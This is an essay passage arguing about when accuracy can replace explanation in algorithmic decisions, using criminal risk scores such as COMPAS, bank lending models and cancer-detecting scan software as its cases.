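A court can check whether a risk score predicts new arrests, but no later event will show that six years in prison was the right punishment. The argument from accuracy therefore applies to the score at most. The judge has to justify the sentence, and Peters and Maclure give good reasons for her to do so in public, where lawyers can hold her to what she wrote. Even Zerilli and colleagues, who argue for a single standard for people and machines, think software should disclose how it weighed the factors.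 Eric Loomis didn't get that explanation of his score, because the developer of COMPAS kept the weighting secret. A court could easily go further. It could require a readable model, since a short list of rules did about as well as COMPAS on Florida data, and it could rerun the score with the defendant's age or record changed. This would be a double standard, since a court can't rerun a judge's decision that way, but I think it is fair.

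The accuracy of loan decisions is harder to establish than it looks, because a bank never finds out how many of the people it refused would have repaid. A lending model usually relies on meaningful facts about applicants and is easy to rerun with those facts changed, so the bank has little excuse for not reporting which ones changed the result. Testing a loan officer with made-up applications can reveal his habits, but not why he refused a particular person. An applicant refused by a model should get a more precise explanation than one refused by a loan officer, because the bank can find it.

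Diagnosis is the best case for relying on tested accuracy, because a biopsy or the course of the illness will often show whether a program was right. If a program that reads scans finds more cancers than radiologists do in patients like her, a patient would be unwise to insist on a less accurate one because it was easier to understand. But a radiologist who disagrees with the program needs to know what it responded to, since it may have picked up a mark left by the scanner, or she may have overlooked a shadow. Choosing a treatment also depends on what the patient wants, including how much pain she will accept for another year of life. A biopsy can't settle that, and she is entitled to a justification that starts from her wishes, whoever or whatever recommends the treatment.
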